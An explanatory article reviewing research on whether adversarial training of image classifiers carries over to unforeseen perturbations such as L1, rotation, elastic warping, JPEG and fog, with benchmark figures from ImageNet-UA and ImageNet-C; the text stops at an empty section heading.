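# Does adversarial training of image classifiers protect against unforeseen perturbation types?

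## What is adversarial training, and when is a perturbation unforeseen?

Adversarial training makes an image classifier harder to fool. A classifier is a program that takes in an image and returns a label, such as "cat" or "truck". Small, deliberately chosen changes to the image, too faint for a person to notice, can make it return the wrong label. In adversarial training, the developer searches for such changes during training and trains the classifier on the altered images. Croce and Hein (2020) retested more than 50 published models in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* and concluded that the most robust ones relied on variations of this method.

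The search for adversarial examples has to be limited, and developers usually restrict it to one mathematically defined family of changes, most often small shifts in pixel values. An attacker can instead rotate the image a few degrees or warp it slightly. In experiments, the protection has carried over only partly to such changes.

### Adversarial examples and perturbation sets

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. Each pixel of a colour image has three (red, green and blue), ranging from 0 to 255 or, after division by 255, from 0 to 1. An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model misclassifies it even though its correct label has not changed. A photograph of a cat painted over until it shows a dog is not an adversarial example, because its correct label is now "dog".

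No formula captures when an altered image keeps its correct label. Writing one would require formalising human perception, as Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) point out in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, so researchers use a rule that a computer can check. For each image, they define a perturbation set, which contains every altered version they allow. The perturbation type is the kind of change allowed, such as slight shifts in pixel values, and the budget, written ε, limits the size of the change. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) define an altered image x′ as a valid adversarial example of x if D(x, x′) ≤ ε and the model misclassifies x′, where D is a measure of distance. The working assumption is that changes this small leave the true class unchanged.

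We also have to specify what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including all its weights. This assumption is deliberately generous, because a defence that holds against such an attacker also holds against one who knows less. Carlini and colleagues borrow the idea from cryptography, where designers assume that the enemy knows the system's design. With the weights, the attacker can compute the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each number in the image would increase the model's error, and how steeply.

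Most of the experiments on this question use one of four image collections:

- MNIST holds handwritten digits in greyscale, 28 by 28 pixels.
- CIFAR-10 holds small colour pictures in ten classes, 32 by 32 pixels, so 3,072 numbers per image.
- ImageNet holds photographs in 1,000 classes, which many models take in at 224 by 224 pixels.
- ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, built it by keeping the classes whose catalogue number is a multiple of 10.

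### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights θ to make its loss small on average. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label y of image x. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside this objective. For n training images x₁ to xₙ with labels y₁ to yₙ, it becomes:

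$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\; L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which is to find, for one image, the change δ in the allowed set S that maximizes the current model's loss. The sum, divided by n, averages this worst-case loss over the training images. The outer minimum is the defender's problem, which is to find weights that keep that average low.

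Finding the exact inner maximum of a large neural network is out of reach in practice, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. (The name is a little off, since the attack climbs the loss.) Each step has the form

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\right)$$

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns any point that has left the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 model with a limit of 8 per value on the 0–255 scale. One round of that training goes as follows.

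1. Take a batch of training images and add a random offset, between −8 and 8, to every value. This is the random starting point in the set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, keep only its signs, and move every value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project. A value that now sits more than 8 away from its original goes back to exactly 8 away, and a value below 0 or above 255 returns to the scale.
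4. Repeat the move and the projection until there have been seven of each.
5. Treat the resulting images as ordinary training data with their original labels, and update the weights to lower the loss on them.

The weights change slightly after each batch, so the developer has to search for new adversarial examples for the next one. Making the examples takes seven forward and backward passes through the network, and learning from them takes an eighth, whereas ordinary training needs only one. Details vary between laboratories. Kang and colleagues, for example, push each image towards a random wrong label and draw the budget at random between zero and a maximum.

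The fifth step needs justification because the developer wants to lower the maximum loss but lowers the loss at only one point. Danskin's theorem implies that, under suitable conditions, the gradient at the maximising point can be used to lower the maximum itself. Neural networks do not meet those conditions, and PGD finds the maximum only approximately, so the case for the method is empirical. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. This suggests that PGD finds changes about as harmful as any that gradient-following can find, though an isolated worse one could still exist.

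The developer has to name the perturbation set S in advance because the objective is defined over S, the random start is drawn from it, and the projection returns to it. The procedure has no way to include "anything else a person would overlook". The guarantee is also limited to S. If the loss is low for every change in S, then no change in S fools the model on that image, but the objective places no requirement on changes outside S. Mądry and colleagues chose one simple pixel-based set and named richer notions of visual similarity as an important direction for later work. Carlini and colleagues also argue on scientific grounds that the defender must state what the attacker may do, because otherwise the claim "this model is robust" is either impossible to test or trivially false.

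### Three ways to limit a pixel change

The standard sets all limit the size of the difference between the altered image and the original, but they measure that size differently. Here δ₁, δ₂ and so on are the changes to the individual values.

- L∞ perturbations limit the largest single change, max |δᵢ|.
- L2 perturbations limit the Euclidean length, √(Σ δᵢ²).
- L1 perturbations limit the sum of absolute changes, Σ |δᵢ|.

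The choice of measure also changes the attack. An L∞ step moves every value by the same amount. An L2 step follows the gradient, so values with more influence move further. A pure L1 step moves only the most influential value, which is very slow, so Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, had to write a version that moves many values at once before they could train against L1 attacks.

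L∞, L2 and L1 budgets allow very different sets of perturbations. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values between 0 and 1, and *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) describes 8/255 as the most commonly adopted L∞ budget. Changing every value by 8/255, about 0.031, gives a perturbation with an L2 length of √3072 × 0.031, or about 1.74, and an L1 sum of about 96. Both exceed the L2 budget of 0.5 and the L1 budget of 12 that Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) used in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, together with an L∞ limit of 0.03, slightly below 8/255. An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.5 can also change a single value by 0.5, about sixteen times the 8/255 limit, so neither the L∞ set nor the L2 set contains the other.

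| Change to the image | Largest single change | L2 length | L1 sum | Sets that allow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96 | L∞ |
| Every value by 2/255 | 0.008 | 0.43 | 24 | L∞ and L2 |
| One value by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | L2 and L1 |
| Twelve values by 1 | 1 | 3.46 | 12 | L1 |

(The last row needs twelve values that start at 0 or 1.) Training within the L∞ set therefore exposes the classifier to faint noise across the whole image, but never to a few strongly altered pixels. Tramèr and Boneh describe the L∞ and L1 sets as having almost no overlap.

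The developer could not simply enlarge the L∞ budget to cover the other sets. Covering this L2 set would require an L∞ budget of 0.5, which would let an attacker turn any image into a uniform grey square that no classifier could label. Mądry and colleagues make this point against an earlier paper that reported results at 0.7.

Budgets from different papers also can't be compared without checking the scale and the image size. Kang and colleagues used L2 budgets from 150 to 4,800. These are much larger than 0.5 partly because they are on the 0–255 scale, where 4,800 corresponds to 18.8 on the 0–1 scale, and partly because each image has 150,528 values.

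### Rotation, warping and JPEG

Many changes that people barely notice are large by all of these measures. For example, if a sharp black-and-white edge moves sideways by one pixel, a whole column of values changes from 0 to 1.

Rotation and translation is the simplest such type. Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of about a tenth of the image in each direction, which is 3 pixels on CIFAR-10. The attacker chooses only three numbers, the angle and two shifts, so it can try every combination of 31 angles and five positions along each axis, a total of 775 versions of each image. This exhaustive search did far better than gradient steps, which get stuck on minor peaks because the loss rises and falls so irregularly as the angle and shifts vary. The search reduced an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 93% to 3%.

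Elastic warping moves different parts of the image by different amounts, roughly as uneven glass would. In Kang and colleagues' version, the attacker assigns every pixel a small arrow, smooths the arrows so that neighbouring pixels move together, and fills each pixel with the colour at the tip of its arrow. The budget limits how far each arrow can reach horizontally and vertically before smoothing.

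JPEG-coded space represents an image as the JPEG file format does, by dividing it into small patches and describing each one as a mixture of wave patterns. The attacker changes the strength of each pattern by at most ε and then converts the result back into pixels. This is again an L∞ limit, but it applies to pattern strengths instead of pixel values, so changing one number adds a faint ripple across a whole patch.

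In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) express many such attacks in one form. A function A takes the image x and some hidden controls δ and returns the altered image A(x, δ), with the size of δ limited to ε. PGD then adjusts the controls, such as the arrows or the wave strengths, instead of adjusting the pixels directly.

### Robust accuracy and union accuracy

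Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after a stated attack. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues scored 87.3% on unaltered images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack at the training budget. In Tramèr and Boneh's experiments, a CIFAR-10 model trained without adversarial examples scored 0% at half that budget. Any such figure is an upper limit, because the attack may have missed adversarial examples that exist.

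Researchers can combine results for several perturbation types by averaging the robust accuracies or by computing union accuracy, the share of test images classified correctly under every type. Computing union accuracy amounts to letting the attacker pick the most damaging type for each image. If a model withstands L∞ attacks on 70% of images and rotations on 60%, the average is 65%. Union accuracy could be anywhere from 30%, if the failures overlap as little as possible, to 60%, if every image that survives rotation also survives the L∞ attack. Tramèr and Boneh think that the average shows trade-offs between types most clearly, and that union accuracy is the more natural measure for security, since a real attacker needs only one method that works.

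### What can be new at test time

A model can face something new in several senses, and a paper that reports "generalisation" may mean any of them.

A model can be tested on images that it did not see in training. It may resist an attack on its training images and still fail against the same attack on new ones. Ordinary robust accuracy already measures this, because it uses test images that the developer kept out of training.

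An attack can search more thoroughly within the same set of allowed perturbations. Mądry and colleagues measured 50.0% robust accuracy with the 7-step attack used in training, and a longer attack, with 13 more steps, lowered this by four points. Croce and Hein later tested the model with AutoAttack, a bundle of four attacks that counts an image as broken if any one of them succeeds, and got 44.0%. Of 49 defended models that give the same answer every time, 13 lost more than ten points against their published figures. One kept 89.5% accuracy under a PGD variant that used the standard loss but 0% under a variant that used a different loss with the same budget. This is gradient masking, in which a model looks robust because its gradients don't lead the attack to the adversarial examples that exist. Rounding can cause it. If the model gives its answer a probability very close to 1, the computed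 gradient is exactly zero and the attack has no direction to follow.

The perturbation type itself can also be new, in which case even a thorough search of the set used in training would not have found the altered image. A perturbation is unforeseen when it belongs to a type that the defence was neither trained on nor tuned against. This depends on the defence, so elastic warping is unforeseen for a model trained on L∞ noise but not for one trained on warps. The definition includes tuning because a developer who compares ten settings and keeps the one that best survives the test attacks has used those attacks, even if no warped image entered the training data. Kaufmann and colleagues forbid defenders from using the test-time attacks. Of their nineteen attacks, they reserve eight for the main test and leave eleven for tuning and fuller evaluation.

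A perturbation with a larger L∞ budget than the one used in training is a borderline case. It exceeds what the model was trained on but belongs to the same family, and most researchers treat it as a stronger attack rather than a new type. Common corruptions such as blur and fog are also borderline. They may be new to the model, but they are not optimised against it, so they are a milder test than an attack.

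An attack that uses an unforeseen perturbation does not refute the original defence, however successful it is. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defender who claims robustness to L2 changes of up to 1.5. Someone who then fools the model with L∞ changes below 0.1 has not broken the defence, because the defender made no claim about L∞ changes. They still consider the finding important because it shows that the system may be of limited use in practice.

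## Does robustness to one kind of attack carry over to others?

Training a model against one perturbation type may also make it more robust to others, an effect called robustness transfer. Researchers measure it by attacking the model with a type absent from its training. Most experiments since 2017 have found some transfer. An L∞-trained model usually resists other attacks better than an undefended model, but far less well than a model trained on those attacks directly. The amount of transfer varies widely with the pair of types, and for a few pairs it is close to zero.

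### The first warnings

One of the earliest tests used the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, who had trained it against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on the 0–1 scale. Their laboratory ran a public competition to fool the model and held attackers to the same limit. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples*, dropped the limit. They used the elastic-net attack, which has nothing to do with elastic warping. It searches for a change δ that minimises

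$$c\cdot f(x+\delta)\;+\;\beta\,\lVert\delta\rVert_1\;+\;\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2$$

Here f measures how far the image is from fooling the model by a chosen margin, c weights that term, and β weights the L1 sum. Penalising the L1 sum favours changes to a few pixels, but the formula allows those pixels to go all the way from black to white.

Sharma and Chen ran the elastic-net attack on three undefended networks with the same architecture, using 1,000 test digits, and then tested the resulting images on the defended model. The attack succeeded 94.5% of the time with a medium margin and 99.6% with a larger one. When they set β to zero, which leaves a pure L2 attack, success at the medium margin fell to 71.3%. PGD fooled the model 99.9% of the time when they raised its L∞ budget to 0.8, but its changes then had an average L1 norm of 270.5, compared with 34.3 for the elastic-net attack at the medium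 margin.

Sharma and Chen concluded that the L∞ limit is a poor measure of visible distortion, because a few fully altered pixels can look milder than noise over the whole digit. They supported this by comparing sample images, without testing human viewers. The changes were also large, since an L1 sum of 34 equals turning 34 black pixels white in a 784-pixel image. The experiment therefore showed a weakness to large, sparse changes, but not how small such a change could be and still fool the classifier.

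They also tried the obvious remedy, training with a higher limit. The model retrained at 0.3 classified 98.2% of unaltered digits correctly, but the one retrained at 0.4 classified only 11.35% correctly, about what a model scores by giving every digit the same answer.

An attacker can also rotate or shift the whole image instead of changing individual pixel values. Engstrom and colleagues searched exhaustively over rotations and shifts and reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to near zero. Accuracy fell from 99% to 26% on MNIST and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet. They ran the same attacks on L∞-trained models and concluded that robustness to pixel noise does not imply robustness to rotation and translation. Combining pixel noise with rotation and translation reduced accuracy more than either alone. Rotation and translation attacks are also much easier to carry out than PGD, since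 the attacker needs only the model's outputs and no gradients.

Tramèr and Boneh report that in 2018 Schott and colleagues built MNIST models that achieved high L∞ robustness or high L2 robustness, but not both. That work also showed that gradient-based attacks can overstate how well robustness transfers, and Tramèr and Boneh reproduced this effect with their own L∞-trained MNIST model. Under L2 attacks with a budget of 2, the model kept 78.1% accuracy against PGD, which uses gradients, and only 14.0% against the Boundary Attack, which uses the model's predictions but not its gradients. Under L1 attacks, it kept 66.9% against a gradient attack and 15.0% against the gradient-free Pointwise Attack, which Schott and colleagues devised.

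Tramèr and Boneh traced the gap to the model's first layer, which had learned to ignore a background pixel until its value passes 0.3. An L∞ attack with a budget of 0.3 cannot push a black pixel past that threshold, so the L∞ robustness is real. An L2 attack can push a few pixels past it, but the threshold blocks the gradient until a pixel crosses it, so PGD has little information about which pixels to change. Because of this gradient masking, a researcher who tested only with PGD would have reported strong transfer when there was almost none.

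### One type in training, another in the test

Tramèr and Boneh used all their attacks on MNIST and counted an image as misclassified if any attack of a given type succeeded. They obtained the following robust accuracies, in percent.

| Trained on | L∞ attacks (0.3) | L1 attacks (10) | L2 attacks (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered digits | 0.0 | 12.4 | 8.5 |
| L∞ | 91.1 | 12.1 | 11.3 |
| L1 | 0.0 | 78.5 | 50.6 |
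| L2 | 0.4 | 68.0 | 71.8 |

L∞ training gave no protection against L1 attacks. The trained model scored 12.1% and the undefended model 12.4%, a difference of three images in the test set of 1,000. This result also resolves the doubt about the size of Sharma and Chen's changes, because the L1 budget here was 10, less than a third of their average of 34. Protection carried over much better between L1 and L2. The L2-trained model scored 68.0% under L1 attacks, not far below the 78.5% of the model trained on L1 directly.

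On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh trained a wide residual network of the design Mądry and colleagues used against L∞ perturbations of up to 4/255, L1 perturbations of up to 2000/255 (about 7.8), or the same rotations and shifts as Engstrom and colleagues. A dash marks a pair that they did not report. The two values marked "about" are derived from the average over L∞ and rotation that they reported for each model.

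| Trained on | L∞ attacks | L1 attacks | Rotation and translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.9 |
| L∞ | 71.0 | 16.4 | about 9 |
| L1 | 53.4 | 66.2 | – |
| Rotation and translation | 0.0 | – | about 83 |

The L∞-trained model had 71.0% accuracy under L∞ attacks, but its union accuracy was 16.4% over L∞ and L1 attacks and 8.7% over L∞ attacks and rotation. A user who saw only the L∞ result would greatly overestimate the model's security. Robustness most clearly failed to transfer between L∞ attacks and rotation, since L∞ training raised accuracy under rotation by about three points and rotation training gave no L∞ robustness.

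On CIFAR-10, L1 training protects against L∞ attacks better than L∞ training protects against L1 attacks. The L1-trained model reached 53.4% accuracy under L∞ attacks, three quarters of what direct training achieved, while the L∞-trained model reached only a quarter of the L1 benchmark. On MNIST, the L1-trained model scored 0.0% under L∞ attacks. The attack budgets may explain part of the difference between the datasets. A full-size L∞ change has an L1 sum of about 48 on CIFAR-10, roughly six times the L1 budget, and 235 on MNIST, more than 23 times the L1 budget. The L1-trained MNIST model therefore faced changes much further beyond those it was trained on. But the datasets and networks also differ, so the causes cannot be separated from these results alone. Tramèr and Boneh also proved that some trade-off between robustness to such attack types is unavoidable in a simplified statistical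 setting.

### Why a single budget misleads

These early studies tested each attack at one budget per dataset, on small images. Kang and colleagues argued that this makes transfer hard to judge. For example, if an L∞-trained model is attacked with elastic warps of only one size, transfer looks excellent when the warps are tiny, because almost any model survives them, and absent when they are huge, because every model fails. Kaufmann and colleagues later gave a real example, an ImageNet-100 model trained on L2 noise that appeared to resist elastic warping well at small budgets but lost that advantage at large ones.

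Kang and colleagues therefore used five perturbation types (L∞, L2, L1, JPEG and elastic) with six or seven budgets each, making 32 attacks. Each budget was double the one before, with the L∞ budgets, for instance, running from 1 to 32 on the 0–255 scale. They trained ImageNet-100 models against each type over its range of budgets and tested every model against all 32 attacks.

They chose each attack's range of budgets by two rules. At the smallest budget, a model trained against the attack should do about as well as an ordinary model does on unaltered images. At the largest, the attack should either substantially reduce the trained model's accuracy or alter the images enough to confuse people. To show the danger of ignoring these rules, they also presented results for a deliberately lopsided selection of budgets, which made the L1 and elastic attacks look stronger than they do in the full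 results.

Even matched ranges don't make the individual budgets equivalent, because doubling an elastic budget may strengthen the attack more or less than doubling an L∞ budget does. Kang and colleagues therefore drew only conclusions that did not depend on how the budgets lined up. In their main example, training on elastic warps with a budget of 4 or more generally raised accuracy against warps of that size and lowered it against all the other attacks. Even if the elastic budgets were larger than the rest, that would not explain why one accuracy rose while the others fell, so strengthening a model against one type of attack can weaken it against others. Kang and colleagues were not confident that their elastic attack found the worst warps, even though they gave it up to three times as many steps as the other attacks, so the true elastic accuracies may be lower.

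They also compared L2 training with L∞ training, using five matched budgets for each. The L2-trained models scored slightly lower against L∞ attacks and higher against everything else. Against the stronger half of the attacks, a single L2-trained model with a budget of 4,800 did at least as well as the best L∞-trained model for each attack. They called this "some evidence" for L2 training, which is fair because the result comes from one architecture and one dataset.

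### Scoring a model against held-out attacks

Later in 2019 the same researchers turned the grid into a benchmark called ImageNet-UA, short for "unforeseen attacks". In this first version of the work now cited as Kaufmann and colleagues, they trained 48 ImageNet-100 models against eight attacks. Five came from the earlier study. In the three new ones, the attacker controls the pattern of fog, the brightness and direction of falling snow, or the stripes of a texture called Gabor noise. A defender may train on L∞ or L2 perturbations, and the benchmark tests the model on the other six attacks.

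The score has to combine results from attacks of different strengths. An accuracy of 40% is poor under a mild attack but may be close to the best anyone has achieved under a severe one. The score therefore measures each model against models trained on the attack itself, in three steps.

The adversarial training accuracy (ATA) for an attack A and budget ε is the highest accuracy that a ResNet-50 (a standard network) reaches under that attack and budget after training on A. The training budget may differ from ε, since a different budget sometimes gives higher accuracy.

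Second, they attack the model under test, M, at six budgets and divide the sum of its accuracies by the sum of the six ATA values. This gives the unforeseen adversarial robustness, or UAR, for that attack:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

Third, they average the UAR over the six held-out attacks:

$$\mathrm{mUAR}=\tfrac{1}{6}\left[\mathrm{UAR}(L_1)+\mathrm{UAR}(\text{Elastic})+\mathrm{UAR}(\text{JPEG})+\mathrm{UAR}(\text{Fog})+\mathrm{UAR}(\text{Snow})+\mathrm{UAR}(\text{Gabor})\right]$$

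For the L∞ attack, the ATA values at budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 are 84.6, 82.1, 76.2, 66.9, 40.1 and 12.9, which add up to 362.8. The undefended model has an L∞ score of 7.3, so its accuracies at the six budgets add up to 0.073 × 362.8, or about 26.5, an average of 4.4% per budget. The model trained with an L∞ budget of 16 scored 89.1, so its accuracies add up to about 323, an average of 53.9%.

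A score of 100 thus corresponds to an average accuracy of 60.5% under L∞ attacks, the most that direct training achieved. A single model can hardly reach 100 even against the attack it was trained on, since the best training budget may depend on the test budget. The denominator also varies by attack. Fog's ATA values total 449.6, because models trained on fog handle even thick fog fairly well. A model that averaged 40% accuracy would therefore score 66 against L∞ but 53 against fog.

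The researchers chose the six budgets for each attack similarly, by computing ATA at a series of doubling budgets and keeping the six whose values came closest to the L∞ series. For Gabor noise, these were 6.25, 12.5, 25, 400, 800 and 1,600. The match was imperfect, with an ATA of 64.7 at the highest fog budget compared with 12.9 at the highest L∞ budget.

The scores for L∞ and L2 training were as follows. The second column gives accuracy on unaltered images, in percent.

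| Training and budget | Unaltered images | L∞ score | L2 score | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L∞, 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
| L∞, 2 | 85.5 | 59.8 | 64.4 | 36.9 |
| L∞, 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L∞, 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| L∞, 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L∞, 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, 150 | 86.6 | 38.0 | 49.4 | 27.1 |
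| L2, 300 | 85.9 | 49.7 | 60.1 | 33.3 |
| L2, 600 | 84.7 | 61.9 | 71.6 | 40.0 |
| L2, 1,200 | 82.3 | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| L2, 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| L2, 4,800 | 68.3 | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

Even the lightest L∞ training more than doubled the mUAR, from 14.0 to 30.7, and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by only half a point. Up to a budget of 4, robustness to L∞ attacks and to the held-out attacks increased together. Between budgets of 4 and 32, however, the L∞ score rose from 72.1 to 88.1, with a peak of 89.1 at 16, while the mUAR fell from 42.3 to 31.8. Someone who tested only with L∞ attacks would have wrongly concluded that the heavily trained models were better.

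A worse classifier could explain part of the fall, but it can't be the main cause. Accuracy on unaltered images dropped by 13 points over the same range, but the L2-trained model with a budget of 4,800 was even less accurate on them, at 68.3%, and still had an mUAR of 50.5. The researchers suggest that heavy L∞ training fits the model closely to L∞ noise at the expense of robustness to other attacks.

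The best L2-trained model raised the mUAR from 14.0 to 50.7. It gained substantially against every held-out attack except fog, including elastic warping, snow and Gabor noise, which look nothing like L2 noise. Models trained directly on an attack scored above 80 against it, and often above 90, so L2 training closed roughly half the gap between no defence and direct training on each attack. Adding L∞ attacks to the L2 training doubled the compute required and raised the mUAR only to 50.9.

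The benchmark also quantifies the earlier result for elastic warping. As the elastic training budget rose from 2 to 8, the elastic score rose from 68 to 91 and the L∞ score fell from 37 to 31. Training on stronger warps therefore gave less L∞ robustness than training on milder ones, but still about four times the undefended model's score of 7.3. By contrast, a fourfold increase in the L1 training budget raised both the L1 score, from 70 to 87, and the L∞ score, from 50 to 59.

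### The 2023 version of the benchmark

Kaufmann and colleagues rewrote the work in 2023 under the same title, with mostly new attacks and a new score, so a citation of it can mean either version. The new score is unforeseen adversarial accuracy, or UA2. It is the plain average of a classifier's accuracy under eight attacks, each at one fixed budget:

$$\mathrm{UA2}=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{A}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_A,f)$$

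where f is the classifier. JPEG, elastic, snow and Gabor attacks return from the first version, and there are four new ones. Wood overlays rings like those in timber. Glitch greys out the image, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the colours within each bar. Kaleidoscope scatters coloured polygons over the picture, and pixel makes parts of it blocky. Kaufmann and colleagues defined low, medium and high budgets for each attack, and UA2 without further label means the medium ones.

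The new attacks visibly alter images, so the researchers checked whether people could still name the object. Human raters chose the right label for 91.2% of the attacked images, compared with 95.4% of the unaltered ones. The Glitch attack was the exception, at 80.2%, and raters marked another 16% of its images as corrupted or ambiguous.

UA2 and mUAR are not comparable. UA2 is the percentage of images a model classifies correctly at a single attack strength, while mUAR divides a model's accuracy over six strengths by the accuracy that direct training achieves. The main UA2 results also come from the full 1,000-class ImageNet, so the three ResNet-50 models below score much lower than the ImageNet-100 models in the first version. The L∞ model was trained with a budget of 8/255 and the L2 model with a budget of 5. All figures are percentages.

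| Attack | Undefended | L∞-trained | L2-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered images) | 76.1 | 54.5 | 56.1 |
| JPEG | 0.0 | 6.9 | 39.7 |
| Elastic | 4.4 | 11.8 | 11.9 |
| Wood | 6.3 | 23.9 | 19.4 |
| Glitch | 0.4 | 14.4 | 12.2 |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Pixel | 0.3 | 5.2 | 9.7 |
| Snow | 0.1 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| Gabor | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| **UA2** | **1.6** | **10.0** | **13.9** |

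Both kinds of training helped against every one of the eight attacks, though for kaleidoscope and Gabor noise the gains are too small to matter. Both also cost at least 20 points of accuracy on unaltered images. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as the stronger baseline on the strength of its 13.9%. Chance in the attacks cannot explain its lead, since rerunning them with five random seeds moved the UA2 of the undefended and L2-trained models by only about a tenth of a point. (These reruns do not cover variation between training runs.)

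The L2-trained model's higher average depends on JPEG attacks, under which it scored 39.7% and the L∞-trained model scored 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, L2 training averaged 10.2% and L∞ training averaged 10.4%.

### How much depends on the choice of attacks and budgets

The ranking of L2 above L∞ is the finding most sensitive to such choices. It relies on JPEG in the 2023 results, and it also depends on the size of the perturbation budget used in training. Among models with equal accuracy on unaltered images, L2 training has a clear advantage in the 2019 scores only at large budgets. The L∞-trained model with a budget of 4 had 83.9% accuracy on unaltered images and an mUAR of 42.3. Linear interpolation between the L2-trained models with budgets of 600 and 1,200 gives about the same mUAR at that accuracy. The L∞-trained models with budgets of 1 and 2 are also within 1.5 points of the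 interpolated L2 scores. At a budget of 8, the L∞-trained model is about six points below, and the gap widens at larger budgets.

The 2023 results for lightly trained models fit this. Kaufmann and colleagues report the same accuracy on unaltered images (69.1%) and the same UA2 (6.4%) for a model trained with an L2 budget of 1 and one trained with an L∞ budget of 2/255, though the matching figures could also be a copying error in their table. On CIFAR-10, the order changes between experiments. An L2-trained model scored higher than an L∞-trained one in one experiment (45.8% to 41.5%) and lower in another (21.4% to 39.8%). But the L2-trained model in the second experiment classified 95.5% of unaltered images correctly, almost as many as an undefended model, which suggests that its adversarial training was very light.

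The finding that increasing the L∞ training budget harms transfer also applies only to large budgets. In the 2019 scores, the harm appears at 16/255 and 32/255, two and four times the common choice of 8/255, while mUAR barely changed between 4/255 and 8/255. In the 2023 experiments, UA2 rose from 6.4% to 7.9% to 10.0% as the L∞ budget increased from 2/255 to 4/255 to 8/255. These results don't conflict, because Kaufmann and colleagues did not report a larger L∞ budget in 2023.

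The finding that transfer is partial is much better supported. It appears in studies with different datasets, attacks and scoring rules, and adversarially trained models score well above undefended ones in both the 2019 and the 2023 averages. How large the transfer looks, however, depends on the choice of attacks. L2 training would look like a fairly general defence on a benchmark of JPEG and L1 attacks, but almost useless on one of fog, rotation and kaleidoscope attacks. There is no agreed list of the perturbations that a deployed classifier will meet, so no one can say which mixture is right. UA2 also has no counterpart to the ATA, so when a model scores near zero under kaleidoscope attacks, we cannot tell whether robustness failed to transfer or whether the attack at that budget would defeat even a model trained on it. Human raters still labelled 93.0% of the kaleidoscope images correctly.

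Averaging accuracy across attacks favours the adversarially trained models. Union accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under all eight UA2 attacks, is at most 0.7% for the L∞-trained ResNet-50 and 0.3% for the L2-trained one, because those are their accuracies under kaleidoscope attacks alone.

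## Does adversarial training help against blur, fog and other natural distortions?

Adversarial training usually makes a classifier better at recognising objects in images with random noise, pixelation or JPEG damage, but worse at recognising them in fog or at low contrast. These common corruptions come from cameras, weather and file formats rather than from an attacker.

### Random distortions as a test

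Because corruptions occur at random, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define corruption robustness as an average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left(f(c(x))=y\right)\right]$$

Here f is the classifier, c is a corruption drawn from a set C, and x is an image with label y from the data D. A model that fails on one foggy image in ten scores 90% in fog. If an attacker could choose the fog pattern, the same model might fail on every image, because the attacker needs only one harmful pattern per image.

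Hendrycks and Dietterich built the benchmark ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation images, each at five severities. The corruptions are three types of noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four of blur (defocus, glass, motion and zoom), four weather effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital effects (contrast, elastic warping, pixelation and JPEG). CIFAR-10-C is the equivalent for CIFAR-10. Some of these names also appear in ImageNet-UA, but there an attacker optimises the snowflakes or the warp. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test corruptions and supply four extra corruptions for tuning.

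The released ImageNet-C images are lightly compressed JPEGs, and the compression can affect measured accuracy. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that a network trained on Gaussian noise classified 57% of images correctly under the most severe Gaussian noise when the researchers applied the noise themselves, but only 10% of the released versions, even though the two versions look almost the same to a person.

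### Gains on noise, losses on fog

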